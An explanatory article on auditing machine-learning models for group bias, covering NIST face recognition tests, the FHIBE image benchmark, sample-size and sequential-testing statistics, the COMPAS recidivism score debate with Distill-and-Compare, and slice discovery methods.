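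All three companies soon released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of about 31% and 22.5%. Being named in public probably prompted the three companies to make changes, but the second test used the same portraits as the first, so they could have tuned their programs to those portraits. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

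### What NIST's face recognition tests show

Guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising the person, though NIST complains that reporting often confuses the two. A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can make a false match, by matching photographs of two different people, or a miss, by failing to match two photographs of the same person. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, because the system usually can't adjust itself to the person in the picture. If different people from one group tend to get higher similarity scores, that group will have more false matches.

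In its first large study of the subject, NIST (2019) found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. NIST still described the same general pattern in December 2025. Leading programs are very accurate, but most make more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the disparities remained in September 2026 even as the ranking of programs changed.

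A single program's error rates can differ greatly between groups. One program that NIST examined had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 when it compared Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other, and about 1 in 72 when it compared Nigerian women over 65 with each other. The portraits were of good quality, and the threshold was the same for both groups.

Even very low false match rates matter when a program searches a large collection of photographs (a gallery), because each search makes many comparisons. In a toy example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and women never match men. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the gallery would return a false match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men.

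The make-up of the gallery can therefore distort a comparison between groups. In NIST's search test, one program gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. But the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of people from the same group in the gallery gives a rough rate per comparison, which shrinks the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and widens the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. The uncorrected figures describe what would happen to people searched against this gallery, while the corrected figures are closer to a property of the program. The correction works only for programs that compare the photograph with each gallery entry in turn.

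Such gaps may have several causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly because faces resemble each other, and a program may be worse at telling apart the faces of one group if its training data contained too few of them. Some faces might be harder to tell apart whatever the training, but differences between programs suggest that this is not the full explanation. In the 2019 tests, most programs made more false matches on East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not. In the later search test, another program's false alarm rate for any group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. These results fit a shortage of some groups' faces in the training data, but developers seldom publish that data, so the cause remains an inference.

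Misses depend more on how the photo was taken. NIST gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin and one that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, who then appear with their heads tilted. A gap in misses between groups may therefore come from the camera, so retraining the model might be the wrong fix.

Critics object that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that false match gaps appear even in good photographs, and that poor ones may widen or narrow the gaps depending on the program. This addresses the suspicion that bad photographs caused the gaps, but it doesn't give error rates for blurred surveillance images. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) that bias in uncontrolled settings is harder to measure and may be larger than the benchmarks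 suggest.

An operator can protect the worst-affected group by setting the threshold based on that group's false match rate, as NIST recommends. The system will then miss more true matches in every group, which may be acceptable in a search for shoplifters but annoying at an airport gate.

### FHIBE and the search for explanations

NIST groups people by region, sex and age, so its results show who suffers more errors but give few clues as to why. A test set with more detailed labels can help explain the gap. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced such a set, called FHIBE. The team, from Sony AI, collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, all of whom had consented and were paid. These people reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and described their hair, pose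 and surroundings. Other workers marked the outlines of their bodies and up to 33 "keypoints", such as an eye or a foot.

Xiang and colleagues used it to test existing models on eight tasks:

- finding people in a picture, and finding faces
- locating the parts of the body (pose estimation)
- marking which pixels belong to a person, and which to each part of a face (segmentation and face parsing)
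- deciding whether two pictures show the same face (verification)
- reconstructing a face from a compressed code, and sharpening a blurred one (super-resolution)

For seven of the tasks, they could score each picture separately. Face verification needs pairs of pictures, so they analysed it in another way. They kept only groups with at least ten people and compared the groups two at a time with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They then applied the Bonferroni correction. For pairs that passed, they measured the gap as

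D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

For example, medians of 0.72 and 0.90 give a D of 0.2. The team reported the largest significant gap for each attribute. Picking the largest of many estimates tends to overstate the gap, since chance partly determines which estimate is largest. The evidence that these gaps exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for their exact size.

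The models more often did best on people who were under 30, lighter-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were 50 or older, darker-skinned or of African ancestry. The largest gaps were between groups defined by a combination of attributes, and some models did not follow the general pattern. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest of six skin types. Another, MTCNN, did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type, and worst on men of European ancestry with a medium skin type. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a bias in one detector would appear in the other.

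To look for causes, the team trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict a model's performance on each picture from the picture's labels. The labels that most improved the predictions were possible explanations. The team then used a single decision tree to check whether each of these labels was associated with better or worse performance. They also searched for combinations of labels that often accompanied low scores.

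Both face detectors were more accurate on women than on men. For RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was an important factor. Xiang and colleagues separated the pictures by headwear, looked at them, and found that men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect. Women without visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. The statistics alone would not have shown this difference, because both kinds of picture had the same label.

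Three face verification models did worse on women than on men. Researchers traced this gap to hairstyles, which varied more among the women. Face parsing models did worse on older people, and much of that gap came from especially poor results on people with grey or white facial hair. These diagnoses suggest more specific fixes, such as training a verification model to cope with changes of hairstyle. A developer who knew only about the gaps might instead have collected more pictures of women and older people.

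These are correlations, however. Hairstyle might vary with make-up, lighting or some other feature that also affects the model, and only changing hairstyle by itself would show whether it causes the errors. Finding the cause of a gap also doesn't make the gap harmless. If a detector misses bald people, it will miss more men than women, whether or not it responds to anything else about men.

Xiang and colleagues also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two general-purpose models that link pictures with text and were already some years old. Given a choice of labels, CLIP chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of men and 38% of women, and it often misgendered people whose hairstyles were unusual for their gender. It was also more likely to place people of African ancestry outdoors. When the team blacked out the people in the pictures, CLIP became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at outdoor ones,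 which suggests that it had been treating the presence of a person as a sign of the outdoors. When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for men, darker-skinned people, and people of African or Asian ancestry.

### Why two benchmarks disagreed

Two careful evaluations can find opposite gaps. In tests, models that find people in pictures were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET, an earlier benchmark of about 32,000 images. A likely reason is a confounder, another factor that differs between the groups and affects accuracy.

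Suppose a detector finds 95% of people whose bodies are fully visible and 75% of people who are partly hidden, whatever their skin tone. In one set of pictures, 10% of the darker-skinned people and 30% of the lighter-skinned people are partly hidden. The detector will find 93% of the darker-skinned people and 89% of the lighter-skinned people. If another set has the opposite proportions, the gap will reverse, even though skin tone doesn't affect detection in either set.

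Xiang and colleagues found that performance on FHIBE was related to body pose, contact with other people such as hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible keypoints. When few keypoints are visible, something is usually hiding part of the body. When they limited their analysis of one detector, Faster R-CNN, to pictures with many visible keypoints, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that most of the disparity came from partly hidden people.

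This is good evidence about that detector on FHIBE, but a smaller set of pictures makes any gap harder to detect, so a small gap may remain. The disagreement with FACET may also have other causes, since FACET relies on annotators' judgements of skin tone and uses a different scale.

Whether an auditor should adjust for a confounder depends on the question. Someone who wants to know if the detector responds to skin tone should compare people who are equally visible. But if darker-skinned people are more often partly hidden where the detector will be used, it will miss more of them, and the unadjusted figure measures that harm better.

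### How much data a finding needs

Each further division by pose, age or skin tone leaves fewer cases to compare. A standard formula gives the approximate number of cases that an auditor needs from each group to detect a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Rare errors take far more data to compare, even when the ratio between the two groups' error rates is the same. An auditor needs about 2,300 cases per group to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, but only about 200 to tell 10% from 20%.

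Few datasets have enough cases from small groups to estimate their error rates precisely. FHIBE contains 1,234 groups when divided by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, and the median group has nine images. If a model makes no errors on nine images, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 28%, because a model with that rate would get all nine right about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). An auditor would need about 300 cases without an error to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence.

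Several photographs of one person also provide less information than the same number of photographs of different people, because a model that fails on someone once will probably fail on them again. FHIBE has an average of six images per main participant, so nine images may show only two people. The team therefore had good reason to count people instead of images when it excluded small groups.

Testing many pairs of groups requires even more cases per group. Comparing every pair among 1,234 groups would take 760,761 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one would require about 11,500 cases per group, five times the 2,300 needed for a single test. Xiang and colleagues paid an average of $10.75 for each image they collected, and at that price even 2,300 images for each group would cost about $30 million.

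Auditors often merge groups that have too few samples, or leave them out. NIST combines people born in several West African countries, partly to get larger samples, and so cannot detect differences between those countries. In its test of iris recognition, NIST omits all races other than Black and white because the data include too few people of other races, and Black women make up only about 2% of the data. Groups that are rare in a model's training data may also be rare in the audit data, which makes the model's error rates for them harder to measure.

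### Monitoring a model in use

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor chooses the number of cases in advance and tests once. A bank or hospital that monitors a model keeps receiving new cases and will want to check the results repeatedly. If it runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

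Sequential tests remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. One kind treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and takes cases in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. Before each pair, she bets a share λ of her money that the model makes more errors on group B. If the model is wrong only about the case from B, she multiplies her money by 1 + λ. If it is wrong only about the case from A, she multiplies it by 1 − λ. Otherwise her money stays the same.

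If the two error rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so she cannot expect to make a profit. The chance that her money ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality. If it reaches $20, she can stop at once and report a gap at the 5% significance level. To look for a gap in either direction, she can split the initial dollar between two opposite bets.

Large gaps show up quickly. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the best stake would take her to $20 after about 60 pairs on average, whereas rates of 1% and 2% would take about 1,700 pairs. She doesn't know the best stake in advance, but she can adjust it after each pair, provided she sets it before seeing the next one. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues developed this approach for fairness audits in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). She still has to wait for the right answers, though, and a bank may need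 years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Missing and guessed group labels

All of these methods require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, but often nobody has recorded it. As Dehdashtian and colleagues point out, most group labels in image datasets are annotators' judgements of how people look, and researchers have usually reduced gender to two categories and race to a short list.

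Wrong group labels can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 15%, and random mistakes put 20% of each group into the other. The measured rates will be 7% and 13%, so a gap of ten percentage points will look like one of six. Mistakes that are not random can also create a gap. If an auditor used CLIP to guess gender, for instance, it would label many long-haired men as women. A model that made more errors on people with long hair, whatever their gender, would then seem more biased against women than it was.

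One option is to use a recorded proxy for group membership. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. Auditors of loans or public services may have only an address, but they can still calculate limits on a group's error rate. If a model is wrong about 10% of a district's residents, and half the residents belong to the group, the group's error rate there could be anything from 0% to 20%. If 95% of residents belong to the group, the rate must be between about 5% and 11%. These limits reflect what the proxy can establish, but they are often too wide to show whether a gap exists.

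Another approach is to ask people for details such as their pronouns and age, as the FHIBE team did. Hutiri and Hoag, in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), acknowledge that nobody can verify these answers from a photograph. Some people also had a financial reason to lie, because recruiting companies generally paid more for hard-to-find groups. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. These disproportionately showed lighter-skinned people and older people, who were already scarce in the dataset.

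Even with accurate labels, researchers must choose which categories to compare. FAS notes that Black people in the United States may differ in appearance from Black people in East Africa, and that researchers do not yet know whether skin tone or facial structure accounts for more of the difference in performance. Most studies have used a few broad categories, so researchers also do not know, for example, whether face recognition works equally well for Vietnamese and Korean people.

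## How can an outsider audit a model that cannot be queried?

Comparing error rates can show that a model treats groups differently, but explaining the difference usually requires running the model on new cases. Companies that sell risk scores to courts and police forces often refuse to allow this. Outsiders can sometimes still get records of each person's score, a few facts about them, and what happened afterwards.

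The most studied records of this kind come from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as "higher risk".

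| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (higher risk, among those who did not reoffend) | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate (low risk, among those who reoffended) | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision (reoffended, among those rated higher risk) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe (later equivant), replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, also disputed ProPublica's conclusion, attributing it to faulty statistics. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals. Both sets of figures can be right,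 because the groups had different base rates of reoffending (51% and 39%).

These figures do not show which features affect the score. ProPublica tried to find out with a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a fixed weight. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, even after the regression allowed for sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. But such a regression can mislead if a fixed weight cannot describe how a feature affects the score.

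### A readable copy of the score

*Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more flexible method, later renamed Distill-and-Compare. The auditor trains two readable models on data about the same people, using the same features. The mimic model learns to reproduce the closed model's scores, and the outcome model learns to predict what happened. If the two treat a feature differently, the closed model may be giving that feature a weight that the outcomes do not justify. The auditor does not need to know in advance which feature to suspect.

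Training adjusts each model to make a measure of error, called the loss, as small as possible:

mimic loss = average of (recorded score − predicted score)²

outcome loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to what actually happened)

A case adds 0.11 to the sum used to compute this average if the outcome model gave a 90% chance to what happened, and 2.30 if it gave a 10% chance.

Both models have the same additive form:

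prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + terms for some pairs of features

Each h is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. The contributions add up to a score in the mimic model and to the log odds of the outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), in the outcome model. Training builds each curve from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature and corrects part of the error left by earlier trees. The curve can therefore bend to fit the data, and anyone can plot it to see how the model uses a feature such as a defendant's age.

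Two years earlier, Caruana, Lou and colleagues had shown what such curves can reveal in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. But a hospital that relied on the model to choose whom to admit might have sent those patients home. The researchers decided against using the most accurate model, a neural network, because it had presumably learned the same thing about asthma and nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns it had picked up.

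Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 pneumonia cases. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the term and delete or redraw it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Another curve exposed a quirk in the records, which listed 91% of patients with a heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured". The additive model was no less accurate than a random forest, which is harder to read. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the random forest.

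### Subtracting one curve from the other

The curves of the mimic model and the outcome model start out in different units, so an auditor has to put them on the same scale before comparing them. One way is to calibrate the scores by replacing each one with the log odds of the outcome among people with that score. If half the people with a score of 7 defaulted on their loans, for example, a 7 becomes ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

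In their 2017 version, Tan and colleagues instead centred each curve on zero and divided it by its own standard deviation, which removes information about the size of a feature's effect. If a feature affected the score three times as strongly as it affected the real risk, but with the same shape, the two rescaled curves would be identical. For a feature with only two values, such as sex in most official records, a rescaled curve can show only which value has the higher risk.

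Here is an invented example for a lender's risk score, with the contributions of age converted to log odds of default. Applicants under 30 make up 30% of the data, those aged 30 to 59 make up 60%, and older applicants make up 10%.

| Age | Mimic model | Outcome model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.45 to −0.15 |
| 30 to 59 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.02 to +0.22 |
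| 60 and over | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.10 to +0.70 |

The lender's score understates the odds of default by about a quarter for otherwise similar applicants under 30, since e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74. The difference for people over 60 is just as large, but there are so few of them that chance could explain it.

To estimate these intervals, Tan and colleagues trained both models on many random parts of the data, using the same parts for both, and measured how much the curves varied. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two curves rise and fall together from one run to the next. For the under-30s in the example, standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07 and a covariance of 0.0027 give a standard error for the difference of √(0.0064 + 0.0049 − 0.0054) ≈ 0.077. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of 0.15. Ignoring the covariance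 would give a margin of 0.21.

Each interval covers only one value of one feature, so an auditor who checks every age from 18 to 90 should expect a few false alarms. Estimates for neighbouring ages tend to be wrong in the same direction, so these false alarms may occur at consecutive ages and look like a real pattern.

### Checks on scores whose workings are known

Tan and colleagues tried the method on a simple formula that uses New York police stop-and-frisk records to estimate whether a person has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered all three weights.

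They also tested a score that Chicago police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published data had 16 usable features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave almost no weight to the other eight. Those eight were useful in the outcome model, so their low weight in the mimic model was not merely due to a lack of information.

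In another check, the researchers tossed a coin for each defendant in the COMPAS data and added the result as a feature. They raised the defendant's score by 1 for heads and lowered it by 1 for tails. The method detected that this feature affected the scores but not the outcomes.

These tests were easier than most real audits because the data included every feature behind the stop-and-frisk and Chicago scores. The researchers also studied 42,506 loans made between 2007 and 2011 through Lending Club, an online lender whose model they did not know. The comparison suggested that Lending Club was slow to update its scores as the real risk of default changed.

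### What the comparison found in COMPAS

Tan and colleagues had six features for 6,172 Broward County defendants. The effect of prior offences was fairly similar in the mimic model and the outcome model, but the effects of race, sex and age differed. COMPAS seemed to rate Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their later arrests justified. It also seemed to overrate the risk of Native Americans, but there were few of them. In ProPublica's regression, the margin of error was 11 times as wide for Native Americans as for Black defendants.

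COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the mimic model's race curve must reflect something else, such as questions about work that Black and white defendants tend to answer differently. Tan and colleagues include protected attributes in the mimic model to catch such indirect effects. A flat race curve would not rule out racial bias, although they suggest it would. If a lender's model used postcodes as a proxy for race, and the audit data included postcodes, the mimic model could attribute the whole effect to postcode and leave the race curve flat.

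COMPAS was found to rate women as riskier, and men as less risky, than the outcomes supported. A simpler calculation from the same records supports this. Rodà, in *The COMPAS case* (2025), calculated that 65% of men with a higher-risk rating reoffended, compared with 52% of women with that rating. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The mimic and outcome curves were close for most ages, but COMPAS seemed to underrate the risk of defendants aged 18 and 19. Among the oldest defendants, a difference between the curves might point to a gap in the training data. If a closed model learned from very few old people, it may extend the pattern it found among younger ones, and the two curves may then diverge at high ages. Only 0.5% of the defendants in the audit data, about 31 people, were over 70. If COMPAS's developers had equally few, they had little basis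 for scoring this group.

The same scarcity weakens the audit, however. If 5 of 31 people reoffended, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. Tan and colleagues did not find enough evidence to conclude that the curves differed above 70. Even a clear difference would be compatible with several explanations besides a coverage gap:

- The closed model used a feature that the audit data lack, and the mimic model attributed its effect to a related feature.
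- The outcome labels are biased, as arrest records may be.
- The score affected the outcome. Someone with a high score may get closer supervision, which makes an arrest more likely, or help that makes it less likely.
- The developer built the score for a different population or period.
- The outcome model used features that the closed model did not, which changed its curves for the features they shared. Tan and colleagues saw this in the Chicago data, and recommend also training an outcome model on only the features that the closed model uses.

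Errors in the records may also matter, though sometimes less than expected. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included reoffenders whom a consistent cut-off date would have excluded. Correcting this lowered the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, they should mainly raise the outcome model's constant and not distort its curves much. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless questions the habit of testing new fairness methods on such records.

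### A test for missing features

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the audit data lack an important feature. Suppose COMPAS uses information about drug problems, people with such problems reoffend more often, and the audit data contain nothing about drugs. The mimic model will then tend to underestimate these people's COMPAS scores, and the outcome model will tend to underestimate their chance of reoffending. Both models will therefore tend to err in the same direction about the same people. The researchers compared the two models' errors on the COMPAS data and found evidence that at least one key feature was missing.

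The mimic model's weak fit is further evidence of this. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point COMPAS scale, while the scores had a standard deviation of 2.8. It explained only about half of the variation in scores (1 − 2² / 2.8² ≈ 0.49), compared with about 97% for Lending Club. A random forest did no better on COMPAS, so the mimic model's additive form probably didn't cause the weak fit.

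In ProPublica's regression, among defendants who were alike in the other features, those who later reoffended had about twice the odds of a higher-risk score. COMPAS produced the scores before the reoffending, so it probably used some informative data that the regression lacked. Part of that may just be exact age, which the regression reduced to three bands.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, identified which COMPAS inputs were missing from public records. According to the developer's documentation, the general COMPAS score uses 26 questionnaire items, as well as the defendant's age and age at first arrest. Public records supplied only four of the 26 items, and none about work, education or drug use. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's 2018 reply to other critics, states that the risk score has only six inputs,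 probably because it counts each group of questions as one.

A serious weakness of the missing-feature test is that it cannot detect a missing feature that affects the score but has nothing to do with the outcome. Only the mimic model will make errors because of such a feature, so the two sets of errors will not be correlated. An irrelevant question that one group tends to answer differently could therefore bias a score without triggering the test.

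### The argument about age

Rudin and colleagues object that nobody can learn how COMPAS uses a feature by fitting a model to so few of its inputs, and they criticize Distill-and-Compare on these grounds. If older people answer the unrecorded questions differently, the mimic model's age curve will include part of the effect of those answers.

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age on COMPAS scores. According to the documentation, only being older and having been older at first arrest lower a score. So at any age, the lowest possible score should belong to someone with no earlier record and no other risk factors. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest scores show the effect of age alone, whatever the other inputs are. They could check only part of this assumption because they lacked the answers on work and drugs.

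This lower edge was curved, although the developer's guide for users gives age a fixed weight, which would make the edge a straight line. Each extra year reduced the raw score, from which the 1-to-10 score is derived, by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. The developer's researchers replied that the guide offered only an "informal description". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, point out that this description was an equation, and take the reply as a sign that their curve may be right.

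This curve is highest for the youngest defendants, which does not fit Tan and colleagues' finding that COMPAS was lenient towards 18- and 19-year-olds. The mimic model may have attributed to age the effect of something else about teenage defendants that the public records left out.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age effect from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly; with one method, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

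A small fall in error can still be consistent with a noticeable difference between groups. Black defendants made up about half of ProPublica's sample. If the whole fall in error came from a constant gap between them and everyone else, the gap would be √((0.520² − 0.506²) / 0.25) ≈ 0.24 points on the raw score. For a defendant under 33, being four years younger changes the score by as much. The other prediction methods imply a gap of about 0.2 points. This rough calculation does not show whether such a gap would come from race or from something correlated with it, such as unemployment.

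Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression used three age bands instead, but these have a similar weakness. Black defendants had a median age of 27 and white defendants 33, so Black defendants may also have been younger within each band. If so, the regression would have attributed an effect of age to race.

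The age difference also affects error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. COMPAS's gap was about twice as large, at 21 points, and other differences between the groups, such as in criminal history, may explain some of the rest. Knowing the source of a gap does not settle whether it is acceptable, since someone can reasonably object to jailing people partly for being young.

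Rudin and colleagues think the real problem is secrecy, since simple published models predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does. They also found scores that looked like mistakes, such as the lowest possible violence score for a man with 40 prior charges. Unrecorded answers could explain a score that seems too high, but they are unlikely to explain one this low, because only age is supposed to reduce the score. A defendant would find such mistakes hard to challenge, and a mimic model would learn from them as if they were correct. COMPAS remains in use, and a 2026 report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, examines four years of its scores at a jail in New Mexico.

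### Audits that remove or obscure a feature

Some earlier methods measure how a model's predictions change when a feature is withheld. The simplest replaces the feature with random values and measures how much accuracy falls. This cannot expose proxies, because if a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that correlate with it, randomising race does not change the model's predictions.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, dealt with this by altering the other features until they no longer revealed the one under study. Suppose that the person in the middle of group A's income range earns $30,000 and the person in the middle of group B's earns $50,000. The method gives both of them $40,000, and does the same at every other rank. People keep their place within their own group, so income still carries information about individuals,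 but it no longer shows which group they belong to. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the altered data:

indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

If accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, race had an indirect influence of 5 percentage points. The method alters one feature at a time, so combinations of features may still reveal the group. Because it measures influence by accuracy, it can also miss a feature that changes many predictions if as many become correct as become incorrect. Paired tests, which change one detail of a single case, avoid that problem because they compare the outputs directly.

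All these methods require running the model on altered inputs, which is impossible with recorded scores alone. Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017) describes an attempt to get round this for COMPAS by auditing a stand-in, a logistic regression trained on ProPublica's records to predict COMPAS ratings. The audit changed one feature at a time after removing that feature's linear relationship with the others. Being Black was the second most important feature, behind the number of prior offences, and Fast Forward Labs concluded that the audit strengthened ProPublica's case.

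This conclusion depends on the stand-in working like COMPAS, which is doubtful. The stand-in's inputs included race, which COMPAS does not use, and whether the defendant reoffended in the next two years, which was unknown when COMPAS produced the score. Distill-and-Compare also relies on a stand-in, but it tests for missing features and reports how closely the stand-in reproduces the scores.

### Newer methods and the value of better records

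Recent research mostly assumes that an auditor can query the model, and uses substitute models to reduce the number of queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes one such method. The auditor keeps a list of candidate models, queries the closed model on cases where the candidates disagree, and discards those that turn out to be wrong. This takes many queries, and the auditor may end up with a working copy of the company's product.

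A stand-in model can also be misleading until it has been trained on enough cases. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained one to imitate HateBERT, which detects abusive language. The stand-in's gap between groups matched HateBERT's only after about 500 to 750 queries, so the researchers did not base their audit on it. An auditor with a few hundred recorded scores has reason to be similarly cautious.

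The number of cases an auditor needs also depends on what the records contain. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested this for detecting a gap between groups in how often they receive a yes from a model. For one model, the auditor needed 2,349 cases on average with yes-or-no decisions alone, but 708 with logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities. In an easier test, the figures were 191 with decisions, 94 with scores and 77 with logits. A regulator who can demand only one kind of record should therefore ask for scores rather than decisions.

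Other work concerns how companies share data with auditors. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes an audit that protects the company's private data and does not need repeated rounds of queries. *Access Denied* (2025) simulated audits that used summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without access to the model. It found that the ways companies and agencies now share data could make an auditor's conclusions unreliable, even for a simple comparison of groups.

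## How are failures found in groups that nobody has named?

An auditor can compare error rates only between groups that somebody has thought of and recorded, but a model may fail on a group that nobody has labelled. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs, and some models have learned to look for the drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (*Domino*, 2022) note that these models often make mistakes on patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The records may not show which X-rays include a drain, so an auditor unaware of the problem would have no groups to compare.

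A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable feature, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". Slice discovery methods look for slices with many errors, and people then check and interpret the results.

### Searching combinations of recorded features

In a table of data, every feature has a name, but there are too many combinations of features to check by hand. Someone defining a group from 20 yes-or-no features can require a yes, require a no or ignore the feature for each one, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups.

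Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder that begins with groups defined by one feature. It compares the model's average loss inside and outside each group:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

If the effect size exceeds a threshold the user sets and the difference is statistically significant, the tool reports the group and stops searching within it. It then adds a second feature to each remaining group and repeats the process, correcting for multiple comparisons. In a model that predicted from US census data whether people earned over $50,000, the average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates. It was also higher for men (0.41) than for women (0.22).

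Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that stopping at a broad group can hide a much worse one inside it. Their tool ranks groups of every size by a single score, where w is a weight between 0 and 1:

score = w × (error rate in group / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) × (all cases / cases in group − 1)

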